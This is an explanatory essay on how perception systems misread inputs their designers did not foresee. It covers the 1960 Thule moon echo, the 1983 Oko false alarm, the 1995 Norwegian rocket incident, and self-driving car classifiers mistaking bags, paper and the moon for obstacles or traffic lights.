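# Unanticipated contingencies in deployed AI: how perception systems misread what their designers did not foresee

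## From sensor to action: what it means for an input to be unanticipated

An automated system that senses its surroundings will sooner or later meet something its designers did not plan for, and usually it acts anyway. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles when it had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Self-driving cars have mistaken a plastic bag on the road for a large rock.

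Both are examples of an unanticipated contingency, a situation that arises in use and that the system's designers did not plan for. Robert Marks, an engineer at Baylor University who collects such cases, calls it "the thing that never occurred to the programmer" in *The Greatest Threat We Face From AI*, a column for the website Mind Matters. Nothing had broken in the satellites or the cars, and nobody had tried to fool them. These cases are difficult for engineers because their usual defences guard against broken parts and, more recently, attackers.

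### The chain from sensor to action

An AI system goes through several steps before it acts, and an unforeseen input can cause an error at any of them. Suppose a pedestrian is walking toward the kerb as a self-driving car approaches. The car's sensors, which include cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), first turn light and radio echoes into numbers. Classification turns those numbers into labels, marking one cluster of points as a person and another as a parked van. Tracking follows each labelled object from one moment to the next, which gives its speed and direction, and prediction extends its path a few seconds ahead.

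The system must then determine whether to act. A car that braked for every momentary change in its data would be useless, so the software needs a threshold. If the car does act, rules for the situation determine how, such as by stopping before the crossing or slowing down and giving way. In many systems, a person also reviews the machine's output.

Engineers call the early part of this chain the perception system: the sensors and software that turn physical signals into statements about what is present and where. Missile warning works in much the same way. A radar or satellite records a signal, software checks whether it looks like a missile and where it is heading, and an alarm sounds if the result crosses a threshold. Officers then judge the alarm under standing orders.

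The main difference is when a person reviews what the system has detected. Officers can doubt an alarm before anyone launches anything. There is seldom time for that at driving speed, so human review of a driverless car's reading tends to come after the car has stopped. SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary for automated driving, includes an example in which a car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote worker looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to go on.

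Industry descriptions often shorten the chain to three parts. AI Engineer (2025) lists perception, which works out the current state of the world; prediction, which forecasts how it will change; and planning, which chooses turns, acceleration and steering. That is enough for describing a product, but for studying accidents it helps to keep the threshold, the rules and the human reviewer separate, because each has failed on its own.

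Newer designs separate these steps less clearly. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system from the robotaxi company Waymo in which one component fuses camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions, while a vision-language model (a model that handles images and text together) deals with complicated scenes. A diagram in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows both feeding a single decoder, whose outputs include both predictions of what other road users will do and the car's own driving actions. The vision-language model has the broadest knowledge of unusual situations, but Waymo (2026) describes such models as "too slow for real-time control" and uses them to supply hints.

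The chain still applies to such a system as a list of things that have to go right, though finding the step that went wrong is harder. There is also some evidence that merging the steps changes how systems fail. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared eight autopilots, some modular and some end-to-end, meaning that one trained network runs from sensor data to driving commands. The end-to-end autopilots had many more safety failures in test cases that were not among the most critical, which are the cases where a tester would not think to look.

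### Wrong about the scene, or wrong about what to do

A specification is the written or implicit account of what a system should do, and in which situations. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) gives the example "make one milk delivery at each store, driving the shortest possible distance in total", which defines what counts as doing the job but not how to do it. The paper also shows how easily a specification can miss what its author wanted. Someone might ask for a program that takes a number C and finds two numbers whose product is C. Given 14, the program may return 1 and 14 when the person hoped for 2 and 7. That answer is useless but meets the specification, because the person forgot to rule it out.

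Smith also told two stories about traffic lights that illustrate the main division among the cases to come. Some lights detect waiting traffic with metal detectors under the road, and a bicycle often contains too little iron to set them off. The cyclist waits at a red light because the controller hasn't detected anyone. This is a perception failure, in which the system's account of the scene is wrong. In the other story, a tractor set off on a green light but moved so slowly that the cross traffic got a green light when the tractor was only halfway over. The controller had detected the tractor, but its design assumed that vehicles cross at the speed of cars. This is a specification failure, in which the system does what its designers built it to do, but the design is wrong for the situation or doesn't address it.

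A rough way to distinguish perception failures from specification failures is to consider what a competent human driver would do if they could not see the road and had only the system's list of what is present, where it is and how it is moving. If the driver would also go wrong, the failure is in perception; otherwise, it is in the specification.

A perception system can raise a false alarm by reporting a target that is absent, like the missiles of 1983, or it can miss a target that is present, like the cyclist at the light. There is a tradeoff between the two, since a more sensitive metal detector would detect more bicycles but presumably also more things that are not waiting traffic.

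Safety measures can themselves contain specification failures, which can cause a crash even when every sensor is reading correctly. A fallback is what a system does when it cannot continue normally, and the obvious fallback for a remotely driven car that loses its radio link is to brake. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) points out that sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision, and treats a fallback that cannot cope with foreseeable traffic as a fault in the specification.

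Designers intend an automated vehicle to work only within its operational design domain, a set of conditions such as roads, weather, speeds and times of day. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Unanticipated events can still happen inside the domain, because it lists only broad conditions. A bag can blow across a road on a fine day when all of those conditions are met. Another SAE International example is a car that meets unannounced roadworks within its domain and cannot find a way round.

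Perception failures and specification failures overlap more than the traffic lights suggest. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), divides the shortcomings of a working system into insufficiencies of specification and insufficiencies of performance. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives an example of each. A radar with too short a range is an insufficiency of performance, while a car that cannot handle an uncommon freeway sign because nobody included the sign in its specification has an insufficiency of specification. Yet if that car misreads the sign, the event is also a perception failure, because the car's account of the scene is wrong. The standard classifies a problem by where the design fell short, while the test with the blindfolded driver classifies it by where the system's account of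 the world became wrong. Both classifications are useful, and a perception failure often results from a gap in a specification.

Gestures are harder still to classify. If a car correctly registers a person standing in the road but has no label for a raised hand, it is unclear whether its picture of the scene is false or just incomplete. *Drive-P2D* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models that drive, counts an overlooked pedestrian gesture as a missed visual cue, separately from faulty reasoning about a correct picture. That seems like the right way to measure it, as long as the driver needed to know about the gesture.

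### Broken parts and attackers

American missile warning systems have produced different kinds of false alarms. Smith mentions a faulty chip that put random digits into the count of Soviet missiles sighted. The familiar remedies for a broken part are to replace it, or to add a spare and compare the two. These remedies don't help against glare from sunlit clouds, because two working sensors of the same design, looking from the same place, will register the glare in the same way.

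Smith's other example is harder to classify. An operator mounted a training tape containing a simulated Soviet attack on a standby computer, which then went into service automatically when the main one ran into trouble. The hardware and the switch-over both worked. The operator mounted the tape by mistake, but the designers had also made no provision for exercise data on a live machine, so the case involves both human error and an unanticipated input.

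Car standards draw the same boundaries. The ISO 26262 series covers electrical and electronic faults, ISO 21448 covers shortcomings in a system free of such faults, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on a vehicle's security. ISO concedes that the shortcomings could be regarded as a kind of systematic fault. It keeps them separate because ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, whereas with clouds or bags the intended function is itself the problem. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticizes the extra work of keeping the two frameworks consistent and the lack of a clear way to validate a safety concept under ISO 26262 when the sensors are noisy, as real sensors are.

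A perception system may be unable to tell a deliberate attack from a confusing pattern that arises by chance. Researchers have made vision software miss stop signs by putting a few small stickers on the signs. Confusing patterns occur naturally only now and then, but an attacker who has found one will produce it on purpose, at the worst moment, so its rarity doesn't protect the system.

### Who could have known

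In *Exponential Contingency Explosion*, Haug, Marks and Dembski (2022) classify the satellite, the plastic bag and four other cases as unintended contingencies. They assume that every component works without flaw and ask how a design can still go wrong. They picture a table in which each row is a combination of sensor readings. For a washing machine that senses the weight of the load and the dirtiness of the water, one row might be a light load with mildly dirty water, and another a heavy load with very dirty water. Each row records whether the machine washes well in that situation.

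The table distinguishes four kinds of knowledge. Three come from a remark by Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, and the paper adds the fourth. Known knowns are rows that already have a mark in them. Known unknowns are rows that the designers have listed but not filled in, because nobody has run the test. Unknown unknowns are rows missing from the table because even informed experts did not expect the situation. Overlooked knowns are also missing rows, but somebody in the field could have supplied them, and the designers will be embarrassed by the omission. If a washing machine fails in a cold room and nobody had listed room temperature, it matters a good deal whether washing-machine engineers knew that cold rooms cause trouble, because that determines whether the missing row is an overlooked known or an unknown unknown.

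Haug and colleagues call the plastic bag an overlooked known. They argue that anyone with deep experience of driving expects windblown bags, shed truck tyres and debris flying off dump trucks, and that the software's developers should have expected them too. They call the satellite alarm an "unanticipated unknown". This is not one of their four labels, but they presumably mean an unknown unknown, since they say the flaw became evident only after further investigation.

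That sorting seems right for the bag but more doubtful for the satellite, because specialists in optics knew that clouds reflect sunlight, and a rising moon had already fooled an American warning radar in 1960. Whether an omission counts as ignorance or as oversight depends on which experts one imagines were involved, and hindsight makes it easy to imagine too many. Another of the six cases, a strange move by IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, also fits badly. The paper itself attributes the move to a bug in the code, which is hard to square with components that work without flaw.

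The distinction still matters in practice. A company can reduce its overlooked knowns by hiring truck drivers and listening to them. For a situation that no expert expects, it has to rely on trials and experience in use.

### How the system goes wrong

*AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts failures by mechanism instead. It credits the scheme to Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and the safety team at the AI company DeepMind. In a failure of robustness, abnormal or unexpected inputs make the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designer or operator intended. In a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

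Their scenarios are fictional, though most draw on real incidents. In one, which they trace to the 1983 alarm, an American missile-defence system mistakes an unusual glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors at it. They classify this under robustness. The plastic bag would surely belong there too, although Haug and colleagues put the two cases in different categories. The schemes are compatible, because Haug and colleagues classify cases by who could have foreseen the input, while the robustness category is based on what the input did to the machine.

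Robustness in this sense, however, covers much more than perception failure. Arnold and Toner include both the stickers on stop signs and a chemical plant whose controller releases chlorine after a windstorm disrupts its sensors, so attacks, damaged equipment and innocent surprises share a category. This may be convenient for policy, but it groups together cases that need different engineering remedies.

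Their specification category is closer to the case of the tractor at the traffic light. In one scenario, navigation apps correctly detect that some streets are empty and send drivers down them, but the streets are empty because a wildfire is approaching. The traffic data are accurate, but the routing rule doesn't account for fire. The assurance category concerns the human reviewer at the end of the chain. In its scenario, a tanker's vision system is so good that captains have started skipping the extra lookout, and one foggy night it fails to warn of floating debris.

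### Why the Cold War belongs here

The missile-warning systems of the Cold War ran conventional programs, with rules that engineers wrote by hand and nothing learned from examples. Calling them AI, as later lists of AI failures tend to do, is therefore a stretch. ISO regards failures of perception and robustness as particularly relevant to machine learning, but not exclusive to it. Smith had explained in 1985 why conventional programs can fail in these ways too.

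He argues that every program works from a model of the world, and that every model leaves things out because a complete one would be too complicated to use. Computer scientists can sometimes prove that a program satisfies its specification, but such a proof compares two descriptions based on the same model, so it cannot reveal that the model omits the moon. The program's actions still take place in the whole world, including the moon. A network trained on millions of photographs, rather than given rules by a programmer, also has an incomplete model, but what is missing depends on the photographs.

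Learning makes the gap harder to find afterwards. Once somebody had identified the moon as the source of the radar echoes in 1960, the missing provision was simple to state. Haug and colleagues also describe an image classifier that mistook a husky for a wolf. Its programmers had written no rule about snow. They had to investigate the mistake to discover that every wolf in the training pictures stood in snow, and that the network had learned to recognise the snow.

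## Natural signals that imitate the target: the missile-warning false alarms

A network that learns to recognise snow instead of wolves is relying on something that usually accompanies its target. Missile-warning systems do this by design. No sensor can detect an attack as such, so satellites detect the heat of rocket exhaust and radars detect echoes from objects rising over the horizon. Engineers call such a pattern a signature, and warning software raises an alarm when it finds one. In 1960, 1983 and 1995, something other than an attack produced the signature.

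### How Oko looked for missiles

The Soviet Union built its Oko satellites to get earlier warning of a missile attack. Its radars could detect warheads only after they had risen above the horizon, which left Soviet leaders perhaps 15 minutes to respond. Forden, Podvig and Postol estimate in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000) that satellites that detected launches could extend this to about 30 minutes.

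Sunlight makes launches hard to detect from space because clouds and snow reflect much of it, some at infrared wavelengths, and a bright patch of cloud can resemble a flame. American satellites viewed the whole Earth from above and used data processing to remove most of the background. Soviet designers chose a viewpoint with less background to remove.

The Soviet designers put the satellites into elongated orbits that rose high over northern Europe. From there, a satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, near the edge of the visible Earth, so a missile climbing out of the lower atmosphere stood out against black space. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, calculates that this works while the satellite is less than about 12 degrees above the horizon, as seen from the point where an American missile's engines burn out.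 Each satellite was in the right position for about six hours a day, so continuous watch required at least four. The system had seven satellites when it formally entered service in 1982 and reached its full nine only in 1987.

Published figures for the orbit disagree. Forden and colleagues gave a maximum height of roughly 32,000 kilometres and a minimum of 1,200. Podvig, a co-author of that work, later gave about 39,700 and 600. Only Podvig's heights fit the two orbits a day that both works report. An orbit's period depends only on the average of its greatest and smallest distances from the Earth's centre (Kepler's third law). Podvig's heights give a period of about 717 minutes, close to the 718 he reports, while the earlier heights give about 578.

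A filter on the infrared detector blocked much of the remaining sunlight. Forden and colleagues believe it let through only a narrow band, either around 2.7 micrometres, where hot water vapour and carbon dioxide both radiate strongly, or around 4.3 micrometres, where carbon dioxide does. Burning rocket fuel produces mainly these two gases, so the exhaust plume glows brightly in those bands. The atmosphere contains the same gases, but they are cold, and they absorb light at these wavelengths while emitting little. Sunlight reflected from a cloud near the edge of the Earth has to cross a long stretch of this absorbing air to reach the satellite. The plume therefore appears bright against a dark Earth.

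The same air also absorbs the missile's light, however. A satellite cannot detect the plume until the missile reaches an altitude of 10 to 15 kilometres at 2.7 micrometres, or 30 to 40 kilometres at 4.3 micrometres. The designers gave up detection during the first minute or so of flight in exchange for fewer false alarms.

### Five launches from Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command at Serpukhov-15, the secret bunker south of Moscow where officers monitored the satellites. In an interview for The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999), he recalled that alarms went off and the word "Start", which in Russian can mean a rocket launch, flashed on the panel in front of him. The computer had compared a satellite's signal with the static and reported that one missile had left an American base. It then reported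 four more, one after another.

Petrov's job was to evaluate the satellite data and say whether a warning was valid. He had no role in carrying out a counterstrike, though in some retellings the computer orders one and he refuses. He reported to the headquarters of the warning system, which reported to the general staff, which would consult the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, about whether to retaliate. The Soviet posture was probably to launch under attack rather than on a warning, according to a case study by Chatham House, the British policy institute. This casts doubt on the milder claim, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, that Soviet protocol called for a nuclear attack in response.

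The alarm went beyond the bunker. Petrov said that a report of a single launch would not normally have gone straight to the general staff, but these reports arrived so quickly that the system alerted the staff automatically before he could judge them. Forden and colleagues consider this possible because the staff seem to have been calling Petrov for more information. Accounts differ on what he told his superiors. The BBC says he decided not to report the launches, while the Post says he told them the alarm was false. The Post's version fits better if the general staff already knew about the alarm.

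Petrov gave several reasons for his disbelief. The best known is that superiors had told him many times that an American attack would be massive. He reasoned that five missiles could do little damage, so no country would start a nuclear war with so few. This was a judgment about how Americans would fight, and it required no understanding of the sensor. It also depended on luck, because the number of false launches had nothing to do with anyone's strategy. Forden suggests in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that the Soviet Union might have launched its missiles if the system had reported hundreds of launches.

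Another reason was that Soviet ground radars had detected nothing. This was weaker evidence than it sounds, because Petrov decided less than five minutes after the alert began. If satellites gave 30 minutes' warning and radars gave 15, the radars would not have detected even a real attack until about 15 minutes after the satellites did.

Petrov also distrusted the equipment. He had worked on the satellite system since its beginnings in the 1970s, and he said that the authorities had rushed it into service while it was still "raw". The early satellites' record supports him. They carried explosive charges that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and Podvig counts 11 out of 31 that destroyed themselves this way before the designers removed the charges in 1983. Chatham House adds that the console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made Petrov more suspicious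 because he did not think the system could reach that rating under the conditions.

None of this made Petrov certain, and he later put the odds that the attack was real at about even. But how much to trust an alarm also depends on how rare real attacks are.

### The cloud explanation

Petrov and others told the Post that the fault was eventually traced to sunlight reflecting off cloud tops. Forden and colleagues tried to work out how this could happen in a system carefully arranged to keep sunlight out.

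Clouds usually reflect sunlight diffusely, scattering it in every direction, so only a little reaches any one satellite. The grazing view and the infrared filter could cope with that amount. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, the American missile fields and a satellite could line up so that high clouds acted as mirrors, sending most of the light in a single direction (specular reflection). The satellite then received many times more light than the design allowed for.

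In this reconstruction, the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was aligned with the sun and Malmstrom Air Force Base, the main missile field in Montana, when the alarm sounded. The clouds' altitude also mattered because high clouds have much less air above them, so the atmosphere would have absorbed less of their light than the designers expected. As the sun lit successive clouds, the computer would have reported a series of launches.

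Much of this is inference. Forden and colleagues call it "the guess now", describe their analysis as speculation, and offer no weather observations of high clouds over Montana that day. The time of day is also a problem for the explanation, because shortly after midnight in Moscow is early afternoon in Montana, when the late-September sun is about 40 degrees above the horizon. A level mirror would reflect sunlight upward at the same angle, well above a satellite that was less than 12 degrees above the horizon. Cloud tops are rarely level, so the explanation is still possible, but the alignment was probably less exact than the published description suggests.

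Chatham House reports that Petrov checked the readings from other Oko satellites and found that they matched. This is also hard to reconcile with reflected sunlight, because a mirror-like reflection toward one satellite should have missed the others. Sunlit clouds are still the best explanation available, and Soviet sources gave the same one, but the details are less certain than most retellings imply.

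The designers had anticipated sunlit clouds and chose the grazing view partly to guard against them. Podvig explains that they also overlapped the satellites' coverage so that direct sunlight or reflections off clouds would be unlikely to blind all of them at once. The computer had a program for filtering out reflections, which engineers rewrote after the alarm. In the table that Haug and colleagues use, sunlit clouds would already have had a row, marked as safe. The designers had missed how bright a cloud could be. That mistake is easier to make than forgetting about clouds altogether, and probably harder to catch, because a reviewer who asked about clouds would have received a good answer.

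In 1984, the Soviet Union stationed a satellite of the same type over the Atlantic, in a geostationary orbit that matched the Earth's rotation and kept it above one point on the equator. Satellites could then view the missile fields from two very different directions, so a reflection that reached one would be unlikely to reach the other.

Forden and colleagues treat the new satellite as evidence for their explanation, since launching it is how one would expect engineers to deal with a reflection. Podvig's history weakens that argument. The Soviet Union had applied for the position in 1981, for a more advanced type of satellite, and had said that operations there would begin in 1982. The false alarm may have sped up the plan, but it cannot have been its origin. A geostationary satellite was also obviously useful as a backup for a constellation whose satellites kept failing.

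### Moonrise over Thule

The American alarm of 1960 also involved a new system. The first radar station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operation at the start of October that year. The alarm came on 5 October, when the moon rose in front of the radar.

According to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history, the station searched for missiles with four fixed antennas, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each swept two flat beams, which the engineers called fans, across the sky at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. A missile on its way to North America would rise through the lower fan and then the upper one, and a computer would use the two crossings to estimate its path and where it would land. The moon crossed the lower fan, and 20 minutes later it crossed the upper one. At NORAD, the North American air defence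 command in Colorado, the display showed alarm level five, the highest at the time.

*The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) says that the signals indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9 percent certainty. Ray gives only the alarm level. Whatever its source, the percentage can only have measured how well the echoes matched the pattern the computer was looking for. The computer had no provision for the moon, so it could not have included the moon when calculating the chance of error.

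Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues confirm that the radar mistook echoes from the moon for missiles in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a formerly top-secret study that the National Security Archive in Washington has published. They put the system's range at some 3,000 miles, though the moon is about 240,000 miles away.

The confusion is possible because a radar calculates distance by multiplying half the delay between a pulse and its echo by the speed of light. An echo from 3,000 miles away returns in about 0.032 seconds, but one from the moon takes 2.6 seconds, and by then the radar has sent many more pulses. If all the pulses are alike, the receiver cannot match the echo to the pulse that caused it, so it measures the delay from the most recent one.

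Suppose the radar sends a new pulse every 0.032 seconds, which is just long enough for an echo to return from 3,000 miles away. By the time the moon's echo arrives, about 80 more pulses have gone out. The display then shows only the remainder when the true distance is divided by 3,000 miles, so a moon 241,000 miles away appears to be 1,000 miles away. Radar engineers call this range ambiguity. It seldom matters for ordinary objects, because an echo from so far beyond the intended range is usually too faint to register. But the moon is enormous and the Thule radars were extremely powerful, so they could detect its echo.

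Time's *Reaching for the Moon* also describes the moon's reflections appearing on the screens exactly as those of much nearer missiles might have. Wainstein and colleagues write that engineers later improved the "gating", the procedures for filtering out unwanted returns. According to Ray, the permanent fix kept the moon's echoes from reaching the computer.

There are conflicting accounts of the reaction. In Time's version "a frantic flap spread over the continent", and bombers waited on runways for orders. Both military histories describe a much calmer response. They say that the computer did not predict any points of impact, so NORAD treated the alarm as false, and Wainstein and colleagues add that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, did the same. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80* (2012) also describes the report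 of an attack as "quickly understood to be false". Military historians had some reason to prefer the calmer story, but their version explains why people were calm, since a real attack would have had targets.

Wright says no one considered this problem when designing the system. That appears to be true of the design team, but the moon was already known to reflect radar, because US Army engineers had bounced signals off it in 1946. By the definitions of Haug and colleagues, that makes the moon an overlooked known. In its 1957 requirement, the Air Force had even asked for a system that would reject false alarms from natural causes, naming meteors and atmospheric phenomena.

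A spending limit also contributed to the false alarm. To meet it, the Air Force cut the planned number of fans from three to two and postponed the tracking radars, which would have followed individual objects and reduced the rate of false alarms. Thule did not get its first tracking radar until 1961. A third fan or a tracking radar might not have prevented the alarm, but either would have given the computer more chances to detect that the object was not moving like a missile.

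Other false alarms soon followed. Vehicles driving near the antennas caused electrical interference, and so did the signal generators that technicians used to maintain the receivers. This interference produced returns in only one fan, and NORAD staff did not take it very seriously. Then satellites and satellite fragments began to trigger both fans, at Thule and at a second station in Alaska, until engineers installed a modification in July 1961. Engineers found each cause by running the system, and each fix dealt with a single cause.

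The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), an American advocacy group, notes that false alarms have been more common early in a warning system's life. Thule had been working for less than a week when the rising moon triggered its false alarm, and Oko had been in formal service for about a year when sunlit clouds triggered one there. Forden thinks the 1983 alignment may have been the first since the system became operational. If so, a first few months without false alarms would have been poor evidence that the design was sound, because the system had not yet been tested by that alignment.

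### The rocket that looked like a Trident

On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a large multistage rocket, an object much more like a missile than clouds or the moon. The radars measured its height and speed well enough, and the mistake came in classifying it. At Thule, the mistake had come earlier, in measuring the moon's distance, which came out far too small.

NASA and Norwegian scientists had launched the rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Research flights from Andøya were routine, but this one used a four-stage Black Brant XII, which was not the usual type of rocket. Forden and colleagues compared its flight with that of the Trident, an American submarine-launched nuclear missile, and found a series of coincidental similarities.

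The first and second stages fell away too low for the radars to detect. The third stage also burned out below the radar horizon, but its momentum carried it up into view. It then trailed the rest of the rocket at about the same speed and distance as a Trident's discarded first stage trails the missile. By then the fourth stage was burning at about the height and speed of a Trident's second stage. The rocket then threw off its nose cone, also at about the height and speed at which a Trident does. Russian radars had too little resolution to show the shape or size of these objects, so they could detect only several objects moving as the parts of a Trident would.

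There was only one rocket and it was flying away from Russia, which still counted against an attack, but a known military tactic could explain both facts. The rocket's path crossed the route that missiles from the main American fields would take to Moscow. A single Trident could release several warheads there and explode them at high altitude, blinding the radars before a larger attack arrived.

Russia has never released official details, so accounts of the alarm are partly reconstructed. Forden and colleagues are nearly certain that the radar computers were programmed to raise an alarm when they detected this combination of signs. Forden writes that President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had for the first time activated his "nuclear football", the device that connects a Russian president to his military advisers. Chatham House, however, says it is unclear whether Yeltsin became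 involved immediately, later that day or after the event. Forden's statement that Russia was briefly "poised" to launch a full-scale attack therefore seems stronger than the evidence allows.

Russian leaders had a second source of information, the Oko satellites. The set was nearly full in 1995 and could show that no missiles had left the American fields. It could not rule out an attack by submarines, because it did not cover the oceans reliably. This may be why the military reportedly followed the rocket for about ten minutes, until it was near its highest point, before ending the alert.

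Norway's foreign ministry had sent a letter about the launch to neighbouring countries, including Russia. Somebody in the Russian government may well have known what the rocket was, but nobody knows whether the letter reached the people responsible for the radars. Getting it to them would have been a simpler and more effective way to prevent the alarm than any improvement to the radar.

### Why a matching signature is not enough

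A missile launch produces a bright infrared source in a certain place, so this kind of alarm rule, which looks for such sources, should rarely miss a launch. But designers can conclude that every such source is a launch only if they know that nothing else in view can produce the same signal. They cannot learn this by studying missiles alone. They also have to study clouds, moons and research rockets, and there is no obvious point at which to stop.

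Running more checks does little good if they all examine the same signal. In 1983, more than 30 computer checks confirmed the supposed attack, according to the South China Morning Post's *No Hollywood ending for the man who saved the world*. If clouds caused the alarm, and the checks all worked from the satellite's reading of the light, their agreement added almost no evidence that the attack was real. Evidence from another source, such as the satellites' view of the missile fields in 1995, is worth much more. Raw satellite data also helped to end the American alarm of 1979, but in that case the false attack came from a training tape, and no sensor had misread anything.

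Designers can make the signature stricter, but then the system may miss real attacks. Podvig writes that the Soviet military mainly wanted Oko to detect a large-scale attack and did not require it to detect isolated launches. A rule to disregard any detection of fewer than a hundred missiles would have suited that purpose and prevented the 1983 false alarm. The same rule on the radars in 1995 would have prevented the alarm over the Norwegian rocket, but the system would also have missed a real Trident launched to blind the radars.

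## Classifiers that must choose from a fixed list: plastic bags, rocks and deer

A missile-warning computer had to recognise one kind of object, but the software in a self-driving car has to name almost everything near the road. It usually chooses from a list of labels that its developers drew up in advance, such as vehicle, pedestrian, cyclist and traffic light. A program that must give every input a label from a fixed list is called a closed-set classifier, and it assigns one of those labels even to an object that isn't on the list.

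### How scores become a confident answer

A classifier takes numbers as input. For a camera image, these are the brightness and colour of each pixel. For a lidar return, they are the positions of the points where laser pulses bounced back, often with the strength of each reflection. A neural network combines these numbers, layer by layer, into a smaller set called features, which respond to patterns that were useful in training, such as a rounded outline or a pair of wheels. For each label, the network multiplies every feature by a weight and adds the results to get a score. The score for "rock" is high when the input has the features that rocks had in the training data.

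Scores can be any size, positive or negative, so a last step converts them into probabilities. The usual method is the softmax formula:

probability of a label = e^(its score) ÷ the sum of e^(score) over all labels

Here e is about 2.718. Raising e to the power of a score always gives a positive number, and dividing each of these numbers by their total gives probabilities that add up to one.

Suppose that a plastic bag lies in the road and the classifier has only three labels.

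| Label | Score | e^(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.116 |
| Pedestrian | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.026 |
| Rock | 4.0 | 54.60 | 0.858 |

The classifier labels the bag a rock, with a probability of 0.86. That number is easy to misread because it is calculated as if the object must be a rock, a vehicle or a pedestrian. If the developers added a label for plastic bags and the bag scored 5.0 on it, the probability of "rock" would drop to 0.26, even though the image was the same.

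The formula also ignores how well the input fits the list as a whole. Subtracting 10 from every score in the table would mean that the bag matches all three labels very poorly, but the probabilities would stay the same because the common factor e^(−10) cancels out. Training doesn't correct this. Every training example has a right answer on the list, and training pushes the probability of that answer towards one, so it never penalizes the network for being confident about a bag.

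Developers can add an "other" label, but the classifier needs training examples for it too, and no collection of photographs covers everything that is not a vehicle, a pedestrian or a rock. Other methods try to flag unfamiliar inputs without relying on such a label.

In July 2021, a Tesla owner named Jordan Nelson posted a video in which the car mistook a low, yellowish moon for a traffic light. The radar at Thule had also misread the moon, in 1960. The car's screen kept showing a yellow light ahead, and Nelson said that the car kept trying to slow down. Its software evidently had a label for yellow lights but presumably none for the moon.

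Google's test cars had some protection against this mistake. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hidden Obstacles for Google's Self-Driving Cars* (2014), the cars got the locations of traffic lights from a map made in advance and used cameras to detect the colour. A car that looks for lights only where the map shows them should ignore the moon in most places, but it would also ignore a traffic light installed after the map was made.

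### Where the bag, the rock and the deer came from

The plastic bag is a standard example of misclassification, but the evidence for it is fairly thin. Haug and colleagues write that a car can classify a stationary bag as a large rock and mistake a windblown one for a deer. Their source for the rock is a brief remark that lidar may mistake harmless objects, such as plastic bags, for obstacles, with no mention of rocks. Their source for the deer is McBride's *The Ethics of Driverless Cars*, which lists bags blowing across the road among the unusual conditions that cars will learn to manage, but doesn't mention deer. Neither passage describes a test or an incident.

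A similar problem with paper is better documented. In 2014, Chris Urmson, who then directed Google's car team, told MIT Technology Review that the car's sensors could not tell whether an obstacle was a rock or a crumpled piece of paper, so the car would try to drive around either. City Monitor retold this as cars swerving around balls of paper "as though they were rocks". Another retelling could easily turn that into a car that labels paper, or a bag, as a rock. The plastic-bag story may have grown in this way, though it could also have come from engineers' experience that nobody wrote up.

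A car might mislabel a plastic bag as a rock, or it might label both bags and rocks "obstacle", which is accurate but omits whether the object is safe to drive over. Both are perception failures, because a competent driver who knew only the label would also steer around the bag. Better training might correct the first failure, but correcting the second requires adding a distinction that the car's designers did not include.

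A car that steers around a harmless object risks hitting something else. In February 2016, one of Google's test cars was avoiding some sandbags in Mountain View, California, when it hit the side of a bus. Claims Journal's *Google Self-Driving Vehicle Crashes Into Bus in California* (2016) reports that the test driver had noticed the bus in the mirror but expected it to slow down or stop. It was the first accident for which Google said its technology was partly to blame. Unlike the sandbags, paper is not a real obstacle, so a car that swerved for it would take the same risk unnecessarily.

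### What the sensors register from a bag

A thin plastic bag affects each of a car's sensors differently. A camera records a pale patch with a soft outline, perhaps with some of the road showing through. Colour and texture help tell a bag from a rock, but a single camera doesn't measure distance directly, and darkness or glare can hide an object. MIT Technology Review's *This Image Is Why Self-Driving Cars Come Loaded with Many Types* describes a fatal crash in which a Tesla failed to distinguish a truck from a bright sky.

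Lidar works in the dark and gives the distance, size and direction of objects (Trop, 2020, *Driverless Cars Still Have Blind Spots. How Can Experts Fix Them?*). Plastic film reflects enough laser light to produce a cluster of points, but the cluster may be tiny. One commercial lidar of the mid-2010s had 64 lasers covering about 27 degrees from top to bottom. If the lasers were evenly spaced, neighbouring beams were a little over 0.4 degrees apart, or about 37 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres. Only one or two beams would hit a bag 40 centimetres tall, and a rock of the same size would produce a similar handful of points.

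The strength of a radar echo is not a reliable sign of whether an object is dangerous. An empty plastic bag may produce almost no echo, because most of radar's radio waves pass through dry plastic film. But dry wood also reflects radio waves weakly, and hitting a wooden beam at speed could wreck a car. The curved base of a drinks can may look like a much larger object to radar, according to *How soda cans, bad weather and snakes present challenges* (reposted by Brown, 2018).

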